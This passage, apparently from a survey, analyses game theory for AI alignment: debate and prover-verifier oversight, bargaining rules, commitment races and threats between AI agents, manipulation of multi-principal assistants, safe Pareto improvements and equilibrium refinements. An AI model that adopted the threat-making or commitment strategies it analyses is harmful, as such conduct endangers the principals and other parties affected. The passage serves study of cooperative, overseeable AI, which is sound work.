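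The story of King Solomon, in which two women claim the same child, shows how the condition can fail. The king wants to give the child to its mother. The impostor would rather have the child cut in two than let the mother have it, while the mother would rather give up the child than have it killed. Suppose both women act as if the first is the mother, when it is really the second. The first woman gets the child and prefers no other outcome. The second woman would prefer another outcome only if it gave her the child, but she would prefer that even if she were the impostor. Neither woman can be the whistle-blower, so no game of this kind has the right outcome in every equilibrium.

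Monotonicity is not quite sufficient on its own. *On amending the Maskin's sufficiency theorem by using complex numbers* (2010) summarises Maskin's theorem as showing that monotonicity is sufficient if there are at least three players and the goal also satisfies a condition called no-veto. No-veto means that if all players but one rank an outcome first, the remaining player can't block it. A debate has only two players, so the sufficiency half of the theorem doesn't apply.

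The necessary half helps explain why debate needs a judge who can check something. Debaters who care only about winning have the same preferences whether the correct answer is yes or no, so neither can be a whistle-blower. If they could also say the same things in both cases, and the result depended only on what they said, some equilibrium would give the wrong answer. Prover-verifier and debate games avoid this because the facts affect either what the players can say or how the result is decided. In the binary erasure example, the prover can't send "1" when x is 0, and in prover-estimator debate, the final human judgement depends on whether the claim is true.

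Economists tried to avoid Maskin's condition by using mechanisms with several stages and a stricter definition of equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports Moore and Repullo's result that these mechanisms can implement almost any goal if the players all know the facts and know that the others know them. The main criticism it describes comes from Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, who later showed that if the goal violates Maskin monotonicity, an arbitrarily small departure from that common knowledge is enough to bring back equilibria with bad outcomes.

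How much this matters depends on the kind of imperfection. *Price & Choose* (2022) studies a two-player mechanism with payments. The mechanism's goal violates the condition, but the paper proves that it still produces efficient outcomes when the players optimise only approximately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows slightly suboptimal players, within the narrow margins above, but assumes the human judgement in the last round is correct.

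## Theorems on bargaining between several principals

Debate relies on a question having a correct answer. When an AI system acts for people or organisations with different aims, whom economists call its principals, there may be no correct answer, only outcomes that suit some principals better than others. A developer can define the system's target as the deal that the principals would reach, but bargaining theory has several rules for finding that deal, and they often give different results.

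### Three bargaining rules

A two-party bargaining problem has a set of feasible payoff pairs (u₁, u₂) and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂). The parties can randomise between deals, so any average of feasible pairs is also feasible. In 1950, John Nash proposed four axioms for a bargaining rule:

1. Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
2. Symmetry: if the parties are in identical positions, they get equal payoffs.
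3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change the chosen outcome.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that give each party at least its disagreement payoff, it picks the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

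In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with monotonicity. Suppose new options raise the most that party 2 can get alongside each possible payoff for party 1, but don't change the most that party 1 can hope for. Monotonicity requires that party 2 doesn't end up with less. Let b₁ and b₂ be the most each party could get if the other received at least its disagreement payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the best feasible outcome at which

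(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂),

so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

The utilitarian rule maximises u₁ + u₂. It ignores the disagreement point and violates scale invariance, because adding payoffs requires a common unit. More than one outcome can also tie for the maximum.

Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible payoffs form a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The efficient deals lie on the line from (1, 1) to (2, 0), where the payoffs add up to 2. Nash's product u₁(2 − u₁) falls as u₁ rises above 1, so his rule picks (1, 1). The largest possible gains are 2 and 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives party 1 twice as much as party 2 and picks (4/3, 2/3). Every point on the line satisfies the utilitarian rule.

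Each party can defend the rule that favours it. If the region were only the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would pick (1, 1/2). Adding (1, 1) makes better deals possible, but Nash's rule gives the whole improvement to party 2, so party 1 can object that it gains nothing. Party 2 can reply that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on outcomes nobody will choose. If payoffs above 4/3 became unavailable to party 1, that rule's choice would change from (4/3, 2/3) to (8/7, 6/7), even though (4/3, 2/3) would still be possible.

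The answer also depends on what happens if talks fail.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1/2) | (1, 1) | (9/8, 7/8) |
| (1, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) | (3/2, 1/2) |
| (0, −1) | (3/2, 1/2) | (3/2, 1/2) |

In the last row, party 1 can make party 2 lose one unit if they don't agree. Party 1 has no better fallback than in the first row, but it now gets 3/2 under both rules. A system that implements either rule therefore rewards principals for making credible threats, unless its designer sets the disagreement point in a way that excludes such threats.

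### Agents that select different equilibria

Suppose each party sends its own agent to bargain. Each agent states a demand, and both get what they demand if the demands are compatible and 0 otherwise. Every deal from (1, 1) to (2, 0) is an equilibrium. If party 1's agent demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 4/3 and party 2's agent demands its Nash share of 1, the total exceeds 2 and both get 0. If each agent uses the other's rule, the demands are 1 and 2/3, which are compatible but leave 1/3 unclaimed.

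Agreeing on a rule beforehand doesn't always help. If both principals are utilitarians, party 1's agent can demand 2 and party 2's agent can demand 1. Each demand belongs to a deal that maximises the total, but together they leave both parties with nothing.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 10. Either driver swerving alone is an equilibrium, but if the drivers select different equilibria, they may crash. Each therefore has a reason to commit to driving straight before the other does. Clifton calls this a commitment race and suggests that AI systems or their overseers could end up in one.

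The problem is larger when agents interact repeatedly. The folk theorems show that, if players care enough about the future, almost any feasible average payoffs are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee alone. Players keep to an agreed pattern because the others would punish any departure from it. In Chicken, two agents might take turns driving straight on, which gives each an average of 0. But even if their principals agree on what a fair outcome is, each agent's strategy may have it going first. The agents would then crash every other round and average −5, even before any punishment.

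Bargaining can also fail because agents start from different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target can't tell whether the threatener is committed or bluffing, because bluffers make the same threats. It should give in only if it thinks the probability of a real commitment is above 20%. If a committed threatener assumes that the target puts this probability at 30%, it expects to succeed and makes the threat. But if the target actually puts it at 10%, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities, a committed agent would make the threat only when the target was going to give in. Game theorists usually assume a common prior, but separate developers would have to choose one and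 build it into their agents.

The most complete remedy is for the principals to agree on both agents' learning algorithms, including how each agent punishes departures from the agreement. Principals who can coordinate this closely could deploy a single agent, but they may want several so that no one system can fail for everyone or concentrate power. If they can only coordinate on a few things, they could agree on a bargaining procedure just for the encounters with the highest stakes.

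They could also agree on a formula for beliefs, such as using the probability that best fits the data both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would work less well, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

Another objection is that the focus should be on agents not knowing their partners, rather than on equilibria and priors. If even one agent knew how the other would behave, it could adapt and avoid most of the damage. This is a fair description, and it suggests building agents that cope with unfamiliar partners as well as coordinating them in advance. But the game theory also shows that making each agent more rational doesn't solve the problem, since both agents in the Chicken example are already following equilibrium strategies.

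### One system for several people

Principals who share one system don't have to worry about mismatched agents, but they may try to mislead the system. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the assistance game to several people and one robot. The robot watches each person act, infers their preferences, and maximises a combined measure of welfare, such as the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff. In the bargaining example, party 1 can break the utilitarian tie in favour of (2, 0) by slightly exaggerating its payoffs.

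A theorem by Allan Gibbard limits what a designer can do about this. A mechanism is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to people who care almost entirely about the robot's later behaviour, and conclude that a mechanism without randomness can be straightforward only if one person dictates the result or only two results are possible.

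A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), avoids this result by having the robot learn from how people do work that matters to them in itself. Suppose each person's rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and they give their own work a weight of β relative to the robot's. In a task with one step, a person who chooses a worse action to mislead the robot loses at least β and can gain at most M from the robot's response. If β is greater than M, nobody gains by misleading the robot, whatever the others do.

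Smaller weights also reduce the scope for manipulation. For a plurality vote with three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of cases open to manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when β rises from 0 to 1. But people have to obtain much of the reward through their own work, which limits how much the robot can do for them. In a one-step task, an honest choice also shows which option a person likes best but not how strongly they prefer it, which the robot would need to know to maximise the sum of payoffs.

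### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals with separate agents may be able to gain without agreeing on an equilibrium. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether someone should let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The answer generally depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that makes no player worse off, no matter how they would have played the original game.

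Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both send one, and there is a war if both demand the desert. The governments don't know which equilibrium their representatives would select, but they can jointly instruct them to send no armies and to treat both demanding the desert as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure and should make the same demands, but there is no war if both demand the desert.

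The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated strategy (one that is worse than some other strategy whatever the other player does), and that removing such strategies doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if you can turn one into the other by renaming strategies, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant to them. Under these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for large games.

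*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken to show how the improvement can work with payments. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving is always better. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then act as the table describes.

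| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

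Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the written game has the same structure as ordinary Chicken. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. By contrast, an agreement to toss a coin over who swerves would give each player 3 on average. A player who expected to dare while the other swerved would refuse it, because they would expect 5 without it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how players can gain by selling a bet to an outsider. If player 2 can't concede, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6. The players promise to swerve whatever they write, to make payments so that each gets the payoff the written moves would give it in ordinary Chicken, and to pay the outsider 24 if both write "dare". At the mixed equilibrium, each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, so the promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3. If the outsider pays that price, the players' expected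 total rises from 16/3 to 6. The sale must not affect how they play, so they can't commit to strategies beforehand to raise the price. This method works for almost any game whose total payoff isn't constant.

These agreements make failing to coordinate less harmful, but both players can still write "dare" and get −2. There may also be several possible agreements, and choosing between them is another bargaining problem. In tests on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements possible much more often but tended to make choosing between them harder, since payments can also shift gains from one player to the other.

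Players also need a reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that do have beliefs about how others will play. These agents are programs that can read each other and renegotiate when their demands clash. According to the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, under certain conditions each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand.

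In the bargaining example, the agents demanded 4/3 and 1. Conceding would have given party 1 a payoff of 1 and party 2 a payoff of 2/3, so renegotiation guarantees them at least (1, 2/3) instead of (0, 0). If this guarantee becomes the new disagreement point, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both split the remaining third of a unit equally.

The guarantee could also encourage party 1 to demand more. If it raised its demand from 4/3 to 1.9, it would still be sure of 1, but party 2's guarantee would fall from 2/3 to 0.1. Party 2 should therefore participate only if party 1's demand doesn't depend on whether party 2 participates, a condition the Center on Long-Term Risk calls participation independence. Agents must be able to verify this condition by checking what the other's program would have done in a different situation. The results also require assumptions about how agents expect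 non-participants to behave, and they cover only agents that commit simultaneously. An early commitment to a fixed demand could rule out a safe improvement before anyone has considered one.

### A unique but terrible equilibrium

Developers could avoid the selection problem by designing games with only one equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be bad. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality of the service is the lower of the two. People care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the agents tied.

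If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses one unit of quality but gains two units of bonus. The other agent then has a reason to undercut it, and so on down to 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and people get nothing.

The bonus can be much smaller. An agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus exceeds one step in quality, so with steps of 0.01 a bonus of 0.03 is enough. The agents' payoffs would then almost exactly match what people want. The only equilibrium would still be the worst possible service, so a second equilibrium could only be better for people.

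### Several objectives, one model

A proof of uniqueness is therefore useful only if the equilibrium is also good. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves uniqueness for a game in which several objectives influence one language model while it writes. One objective might reward helpful text and another harmless text. Each offers the model incentives for the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the incentives it offers are deducted from its payoff. The incentive for a token can't exceed the objective's score for that token multiplied by a weight the user sets.

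The model balances the total incentive Y(x) for each token x against a KL penalty for departing from its original policy π₀. Its best response is to choose x with probability proportional to π₀(x) × exp(Y(x)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy and the total incentive are unique. The theorem doesn't determine each objective's share of that total.

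As in preference games, uniqueness comes mainly from the penalty. The proof treats the equilibrium as the maximum of a single function, and the penalty makes that function strictly concave, so it can have only one maximum. The original policy must also give every candidate token some probability. But the paper isn't consistent about which function the equilibrium maximises. The uniqueness proof subtracts the penalties once from the weighted score, while a later theorem multiplies them by the number of objectives. Each function has a single maximum, but with two or more objectives the two maxima are generally different policies.

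The user's weights also settle much of the bargaining in advance. Someone who gives helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness has already decided how to trade them off, and the game then determines the consequences. The theorem doesn't help resolve disagreements about the weights.

### Competing providers

Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee for users of competing AI providers that holds in every equilibrium, so the equilibrium doesn't have to be unique. If some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, then the user's expected utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would have given them.

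In the proof, one provider switches to the model that is best for the user. The user could then ignore the other providers, and so would do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned provider. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. So if the result is the same whichever provider switches, a switch can't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities. This average tracks the user's utility to within ε, so a switch can't raise the user's utility by more than 2ε.

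The proof requires the result to be the same whichever provider switches. This holds if a provider can tell the user enough to identify the best action, since the user then takes that action whoever recommended it. The providers must commit to their models in advance, and the user must know how those models behave and must respond optimally. The proof also assumes a common prior, which rules out the mismatched beliefs in the threat example.

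Collina and colleagues relax some of these conditions in other versions of the model. In one, the user compares the providers, consults only the best, and still does nearly as well as with an aligned provider. This result no longer depends on what a provider could teach the user, but it still requires the condition on the average. If every provider wanted users to spend more time on its product than was good for them, no weighted average would cancel that bias, and the theorem would guarantee much less.

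## Refinements that discard fragile equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, some may be too fragile to matter. Players might keep to such an equilibrium only because each is certain that the other never makes a mistake, or because they expect a reaction that nobody would carry out. Since the 1960s, game theorists have proposed refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out these equilibria. A developer who could justify one of these conditions would have fewer behaviours to worry about.

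### Small mistakes

Van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) surveys the main refinements. The matrix below combines two examples from it. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first. The number y is below 2, so Out is always better for player 1 than Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | y, 3 |

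Top and Left form an equilibrium. Out and Right form another, because player 1 does best to stay out if player 2 plans to play Right, and that plan doesn't lower player 2's payoff as long as player 1 stays out.

We can leave out the bottom row for now. If player 1 plays Top by mistake even once in a million games, player 2 should plan to play Left, because in that game player 2 gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. Player 1 then does better with Top, so the equilibrium at Out no longer holds.

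Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) made this into a general test. Suppose every player has a small chance of playing each strategy by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of mistakes, each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response to the others' error-prone play as the chance of mistakes shrinks to zero. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Selten's earlier condition, subgame perfection, covered only the parts of a game that are games in themselves, and he conceded that calling it "perfect" had been premature.

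Restoring the bottom row with y = −1 makes Out and Right trembling-hand perfect again, even though Bottom is worse for player 1 than Top in both columns and so ought to be irrelevant. If player 1 plays Top by mistake with probability t and Bottom with probability b, player 2 expects t from Left and 3b from Right, so Right is better whenever b is more than a third of t. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes supports the equilibrium, so mistakes that satisfy this condition are enough.

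Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) fixes this by making worse mistakes much rarer. If one strategy gives a player a lower payoff than another, given what the opponent does, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, where ε also shrinks to zero. Against Right, Top gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and Bottom gives −1, so Bottom must be a far rarer mistake than Top. Player 2 then prefers Left, and the only proper equilibrium is Top and Left.

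### Beliefs after a surprise

Neither definition specifies what player 2 believes on learning that player 1 has not stayed out. David Kreps and Robert Wilson made these beliefs explicit in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, which give the probability of each history that could have led to a player's turn. The strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule implies as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. In the matrix, Right is optimal if player 2 believes that player 1 chose Bottom with probability at least one quarter, so anyone who doubts the equilibrium can identify the belief they find implausible.

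Sequential and perfect equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs, as van Damme explains, so the main gain from using sequential equilibrium is clarity. But which equilibria are sequential can depend on how the modeller divides up the moves, even when the matrix stays the same. With y still at −1, if player 1 picks one of the three rows in a single move, player 2 may suspect Bottom, and staying out is part of a sequential equilibrium. If player 1 first decides whether to stay out and then picks Top or Bottom, Top is better at the second step whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then can't suspect Bottom, so staying out is no longer part of a sequential equilibrium. Proper equilibrium avoids this problem because every proper equilibrium of a matrix gives a sequential outcome however the modeller divides up the moves.

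### Robustness to every small mistake

Proper equilibrium also has a weakness, which appears when y = 1. Against Right, Bottom then gives player 1 a higher payoff than Top, so Bottom is the more likely mistake and staying out is proper. But a player 1 who gives up a certain 2 must be hoping for more, and only Top can give more, so player 2 should infer Top and choose Left. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, because player 2 interprets a past move as part of a sensible plan.

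Whether an equilibrium is proper can also change when the modeller adds an option that a player could already reproduce by randomising. Suppose player 1 can now choose a lottery that gives Out with probability 3/4 and Top with probability 1/4. Against Right, the lottery gives player 1 a payoff of 1.5, which is more than Bottom gives, so it becomes player 1's most likely mistake. Player 2's better reply to the lottery is Left, which gives 1.75, compared with 1.5 for Right, so staying out is no longer proper.

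Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, listed three conditions that seemed necessary for an equilibrium to sustain itself: it should be consistent with backward induction, survive the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and not depend on redundant options like the lottery. Their definition of a stable set of equilibria is much stricter than Selten's test. For every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes, not just one, the game with those mistakes must have an equilibrium close to the set. A stable set is a closed set that has this property and contains no smaller closed set that also has it.

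Staying out fails this test when y = 1. If player 1 is more than three times as likely to play Top by mistake as Bottom, player 2 chooses Left, and player 1 has no reason to change that by deliberately playing Bottom. Top and Left pass because each is strictly better than the alternatives, and small mistakes can't change that ranking.

The solution has to be a set because sometimes no single equilibrium passes the test. Suppose player 1 gets only 1 instead of 3 from Top and Left. Out is then always best for player 1, and player 2's better reply depends on which mistake player 1 is more likely to make. The stable set contains both Out with Left and Out with Right, so it determines that player 1 chooses Out but not how player 2 plans to respond if player 1 doesn't.

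Kohlberg and Mertens were dissatisfied with their definition because some stable sets contain no backward-induction equilibrium. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, met all their requirements with a definition that perturbs the players' best responses instead of their strategies. Govindan and Wilson, in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, proved that any refinement that ignores redundant strategies and satisfies a strong form of backward induction selects a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's original sense.

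### Why babbling survives

None of these tests rules out either convention in the drink game. Each convention is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. Even if the person presses the wrong button 40% of the time, the robot still does best by following the convention. Hunting hare is also a strict equilibrium, so it passes every test too.

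More surprisingly, the tests don't remove babbling from the drink game. Let a be the probability that the person uses "left for coffee, right for tea" minus the probability that they use the reverse. Let b be the same difference for the robot's two matching rules. The expected payoff is then

(1 + ab)/2.

The conventions are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, and babbling is a = b = 0. One way to babble is for each player to choose among their four possible rules with equal probability. Every button press and every drink then occurs with positive probability, so there are no implausible beliefs about unexpected moves for a refinement to rule out. Every rule also has an expected payoff of one half, so no mistake lowers the payoff more than another. Requiring stability doesn't rule out this equilibrium either. If mistakes push a slightly above zero, the person is indifferent between rules and can use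 the reverse rule slightly more often, which restores an equilibrium close to the original.

This babbling equilibrium is still fragile in the ordinary sense. If the robot thinks that a is 0.01 rather than 0, its only best response is to serve coffee on left and tea on right. Van Damme notes that the stability definitions don't capture this difference between strict and mixed equilibria, and describes a concept that does, Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet's persistent equilibrium. Kalai and Samet look for the smallest sets of strategies that contain a best response to every belief close to the set. Each convention forms such a set by itself. Any such set around babbling would have to include a whole convention, so it would not be the smallest. Persistence therefore removes babbling but keeps both conventions. A developer could instead accept only strict equilibria, but many games have none, including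 the preference game with Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle.

### Messages that can't be false

Trembles work much better in the binary erasure game, where a "1" proves that the answer is yes. Babbling is an equilibrium there only because the prover never sends a "1". A tremble makes the prover send one occasionally, and the verifier should then trust it, however rare it is. The prover then gains by sending "1" whenever it can, so a blank indicates no, and only the good protocol remains. Selten defined perfection for finite games, whereas this verifier can choose any probability, but the argument depends only on the verifier responding optimally to each message.

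Mistakes by the verifier also help, because they keep the prover's losses finite, as the pessimistic verifier's small hedge did.

In the drink game, a mistaken press is informative only if people who want coffee make it at a different rate from people who want tea. A difference in either direction would favour one of the two conventions. But perfection only requires an equilibrium to survive one pattern of mistakes, and babbling survives when the rates are equal. In the erasure game, no pattern of mistakes can produce a "1" when the answer is no. Trembles therefore remove babbling when the facts limit what a player can send, but not when the meaning of a message is purely conventional.

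The argument requires false proofs to be impossible, not just rare. Suppose a false proof passes the verifier's check once in a hundred attempts. If mistaken attempts are a hundred times as common when the answer is no as when it is yes, a proof that passes is equally likely to be true or false, and the verifier may ignore it. Selten's definition allows this pattern of mistakes. A verifier that is a trained model has this problem because it can accept false proofs. In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine proved more broadly that any Nash equilibrium becomes defensible if players may take a surprising move as evidence that the game isn't what they thought.

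Trembles also don't help when the prover commits first. In that version the prover strictly prefers to send blanks, and a few accidental proofs hardly change its loss.

### Breaking ties between popular responses

In a preference game, a refinement can select a single policy when the equilibrium condition allows many. Suppose people are evenly split between preferring an answer and preferring a refusal, 70% prefer an answer to a vague reply, and 60% prefer a refusal to a vague reply. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of answering and refusing is an equilibrium. But if the opponent sometimes gives a vague reply by mistake, answering wins more often than refusing does, so only the policy that always answers is trembling-hand perfect.

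Van Damme reports that two-player zero-sum games have essentially one proper equilibrium, which a player can find by cautiously exploiting the opponent's mistakes. Two developers who both required properness would therefore train policies equivalent in the game. The basis for selecting that equilibrium is rather odd, though, because it depends on how each response compares with a reply that neither policy gives. A small KL penalty breaks the same tie by keeping the reference policy's proportions of answers and refusals instead.

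### Signals and shared language

Some refinements deal specifically with signals. Under Joseph Farrell's neologism-proofness (1993), the sender can make a new statement, such as "I want tea", which the receiver understands but need not believe. The statement is credible if it is true of exactly those senders who would gain from being believed. An equilibrium fails if a credible statement is available. Babbling fails because "I want tea", if believed, would raise the chance of getting the preferred drink from one half to 1 for a person who wants tea and lower it to 0 for a person who wants coffee. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this condition.

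The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, rejects equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs about signals nobody sends in equilibrium. On seeing such a signal, the receiver should rule out any type of sender who would do worse by sending it than in the equilibrium, however favourably the receiver responded. The equilibrium fails if one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by sending the signal.

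Suppose the right button is stiff, so that pressing it reduces the person's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the person always presses left and the robot always serves coffee. A person who wants coffee gets 1, and could get at most 0.9 by pressing right, so a right press must come from someone who wants tea. The robot should respond with tea, which raises that person's payoff from 0 to 0.9, so the equilibrium fails. But if the robot picks the drink by coin toss whichever button the person presses, both kinds of person get 0.5 on average and could get up to 0.9 by pressing right. The criterion then can't rule out either kind as the source of a right press, so this babbling equilibrium survives.

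In *Credible signals*, Streb (2018) proposes that a deviation is credible only if it belongs to another equilibrium in which payoffs are at least as high. With the coin-tossing robot, "right for tea" belongs to one such equilibrium and "right for coffee" to another, so this condition doesn't seem to settle what a right press means either.

A common objection is that these refinements presuppose the shared language they are supposed to explain. Farrell's condition requires a statement that already means "I want tea" even though nobody uses it in equilibrium. Two unlabelled buttons provide no such statement, and players who had one wouldn't need the buttons. The intuitive criterion requires less, but the receiver must still treat an unexpected press as a deliberate argument, and both players must know which equilibrium it departs from. The objection is weaker for a chatbot, because people can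 tell it what they want in English. But then English already selects the equilibrium, and the refinement adds little.

The intuitive criterion also can't correct a bad convention that uses every signal, because it applies only to unused ones. In the backwards convention for paperclips and staples, people with different values of θ use all three of their possible moves between them.

### The consistency impossibility

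Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that no refinement can discard any Nash equilibria while meeting three conditions that look harmless:

1. Existence: every game has at least one solution.
2. One-person rationality: in a game with one player, the solutions are the options with the highest payoff.
3. Consistency: if some players commit to their part of a solution, the other players' parts are a solution of the game that remains.

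Nash equilibrium meets all three. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form*, had already shown that one-person rationality, consistency and a converse of consistency together characterise it. If all players but one commit to their parts of a solution, consistency and one-person rationality imply that the remaining player's strategy is a best response, so every solution is a Nash equilibrium. Norde and colleagues' theorem also shows, surprisingly, that every Nash equilibrium must be a solution.

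For example, two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A larger game adds a third player, who can wait or intervene. If the third player waits, the other two play the original game. If the third player intervenes, each of the others gets 2 for A and 0 for B. The third player gets 0.9 for intervening. For waiting, the third player gets 1 if the first player chooses A and 0 otherwise.

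The third player will wait only if A is at least 90% likely, and intervening makes A the best choice for both of the others. The larger game therefore has only one equilibrium, in which both choose A and the third player waits. By existence, this equilibrium must be a solution. If the third player commits to waiting, the original game remains, so by consistency both choosing A must be a solution of that game. A mirror-image game shows the same for B, so no refinement that meets the conditions can discard either convention.

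The theorem covers all finite games in which players may randomise, as well as games with continuous choices and suitably well-behaved payoffs. Perfect and proper equilibria always exist and satisfy one-person rationality, so both concepts must violate consistency. That violation may be acceptable. In the example, the third player is the reason to expect A, and consistency requires the other two to disregard that reason once the third player has committed. A developer who thinks people's surroundings help determine which convention they use can reasonably reject consistency.

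Another response is to recommend a set of strategies for each player, as Dufwenberg, Norde and colleagues propose in *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions and a new direction*. They extend the consistency principle to such recommendations and find that these have desirable properties that solutions made up of single strategy combinations lack.

The impossibility also doesn't apply if a developer considers only common-payoff games, such as assistance games. In the example, the third player's payoffs differ from the others', so the larger game is not a common-payoff game. In common-payoff games, choosing the joint policies with the highest payoff meets all three conditions. Every finite game has a best joint policy, a single player picks the best option, and if some players commit to their part of a best joint policy, the others can't do better than playing theirs.

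## Rules that pick one equilibrium, and the cost of computing them

Specifying the joint policy with the highest payoff doesn't pick one equilibrium when policies tie, as the drink game's two conventions do, or when players have different interests. Economists have looked for rules that do so in these cases too.

### One solution for every game

The most ambitious attempt, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, aims to assign exactly one equilibrium to every finite game, so that rational players who know only the game can predict each other. They required the choice to depend only on the game's structure, so renaming the strategies or changing the units of a player's payoffs must not affect it. Such a theory can't satisfy all of Norde and colleagues' conditions, because together they rule out discarding any Nash equilibrium.

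Harsanyi and Selten compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance takes into account how much the players lose if they fail to coordinate. In a game with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from switching alone.

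| Equilibrium of the stag hunt | Payoff to each hunter | Loss from switching alone | Product of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 |

Both players hunting stag gives the higher payoffs, but both hunting hare is risk-dominant, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 9 at hare and 1 at stag. Each player's losses, 3 at hare and 1 at stag, also imply that hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner will do so with probability above 3/(3 + 1), or three-quarters.

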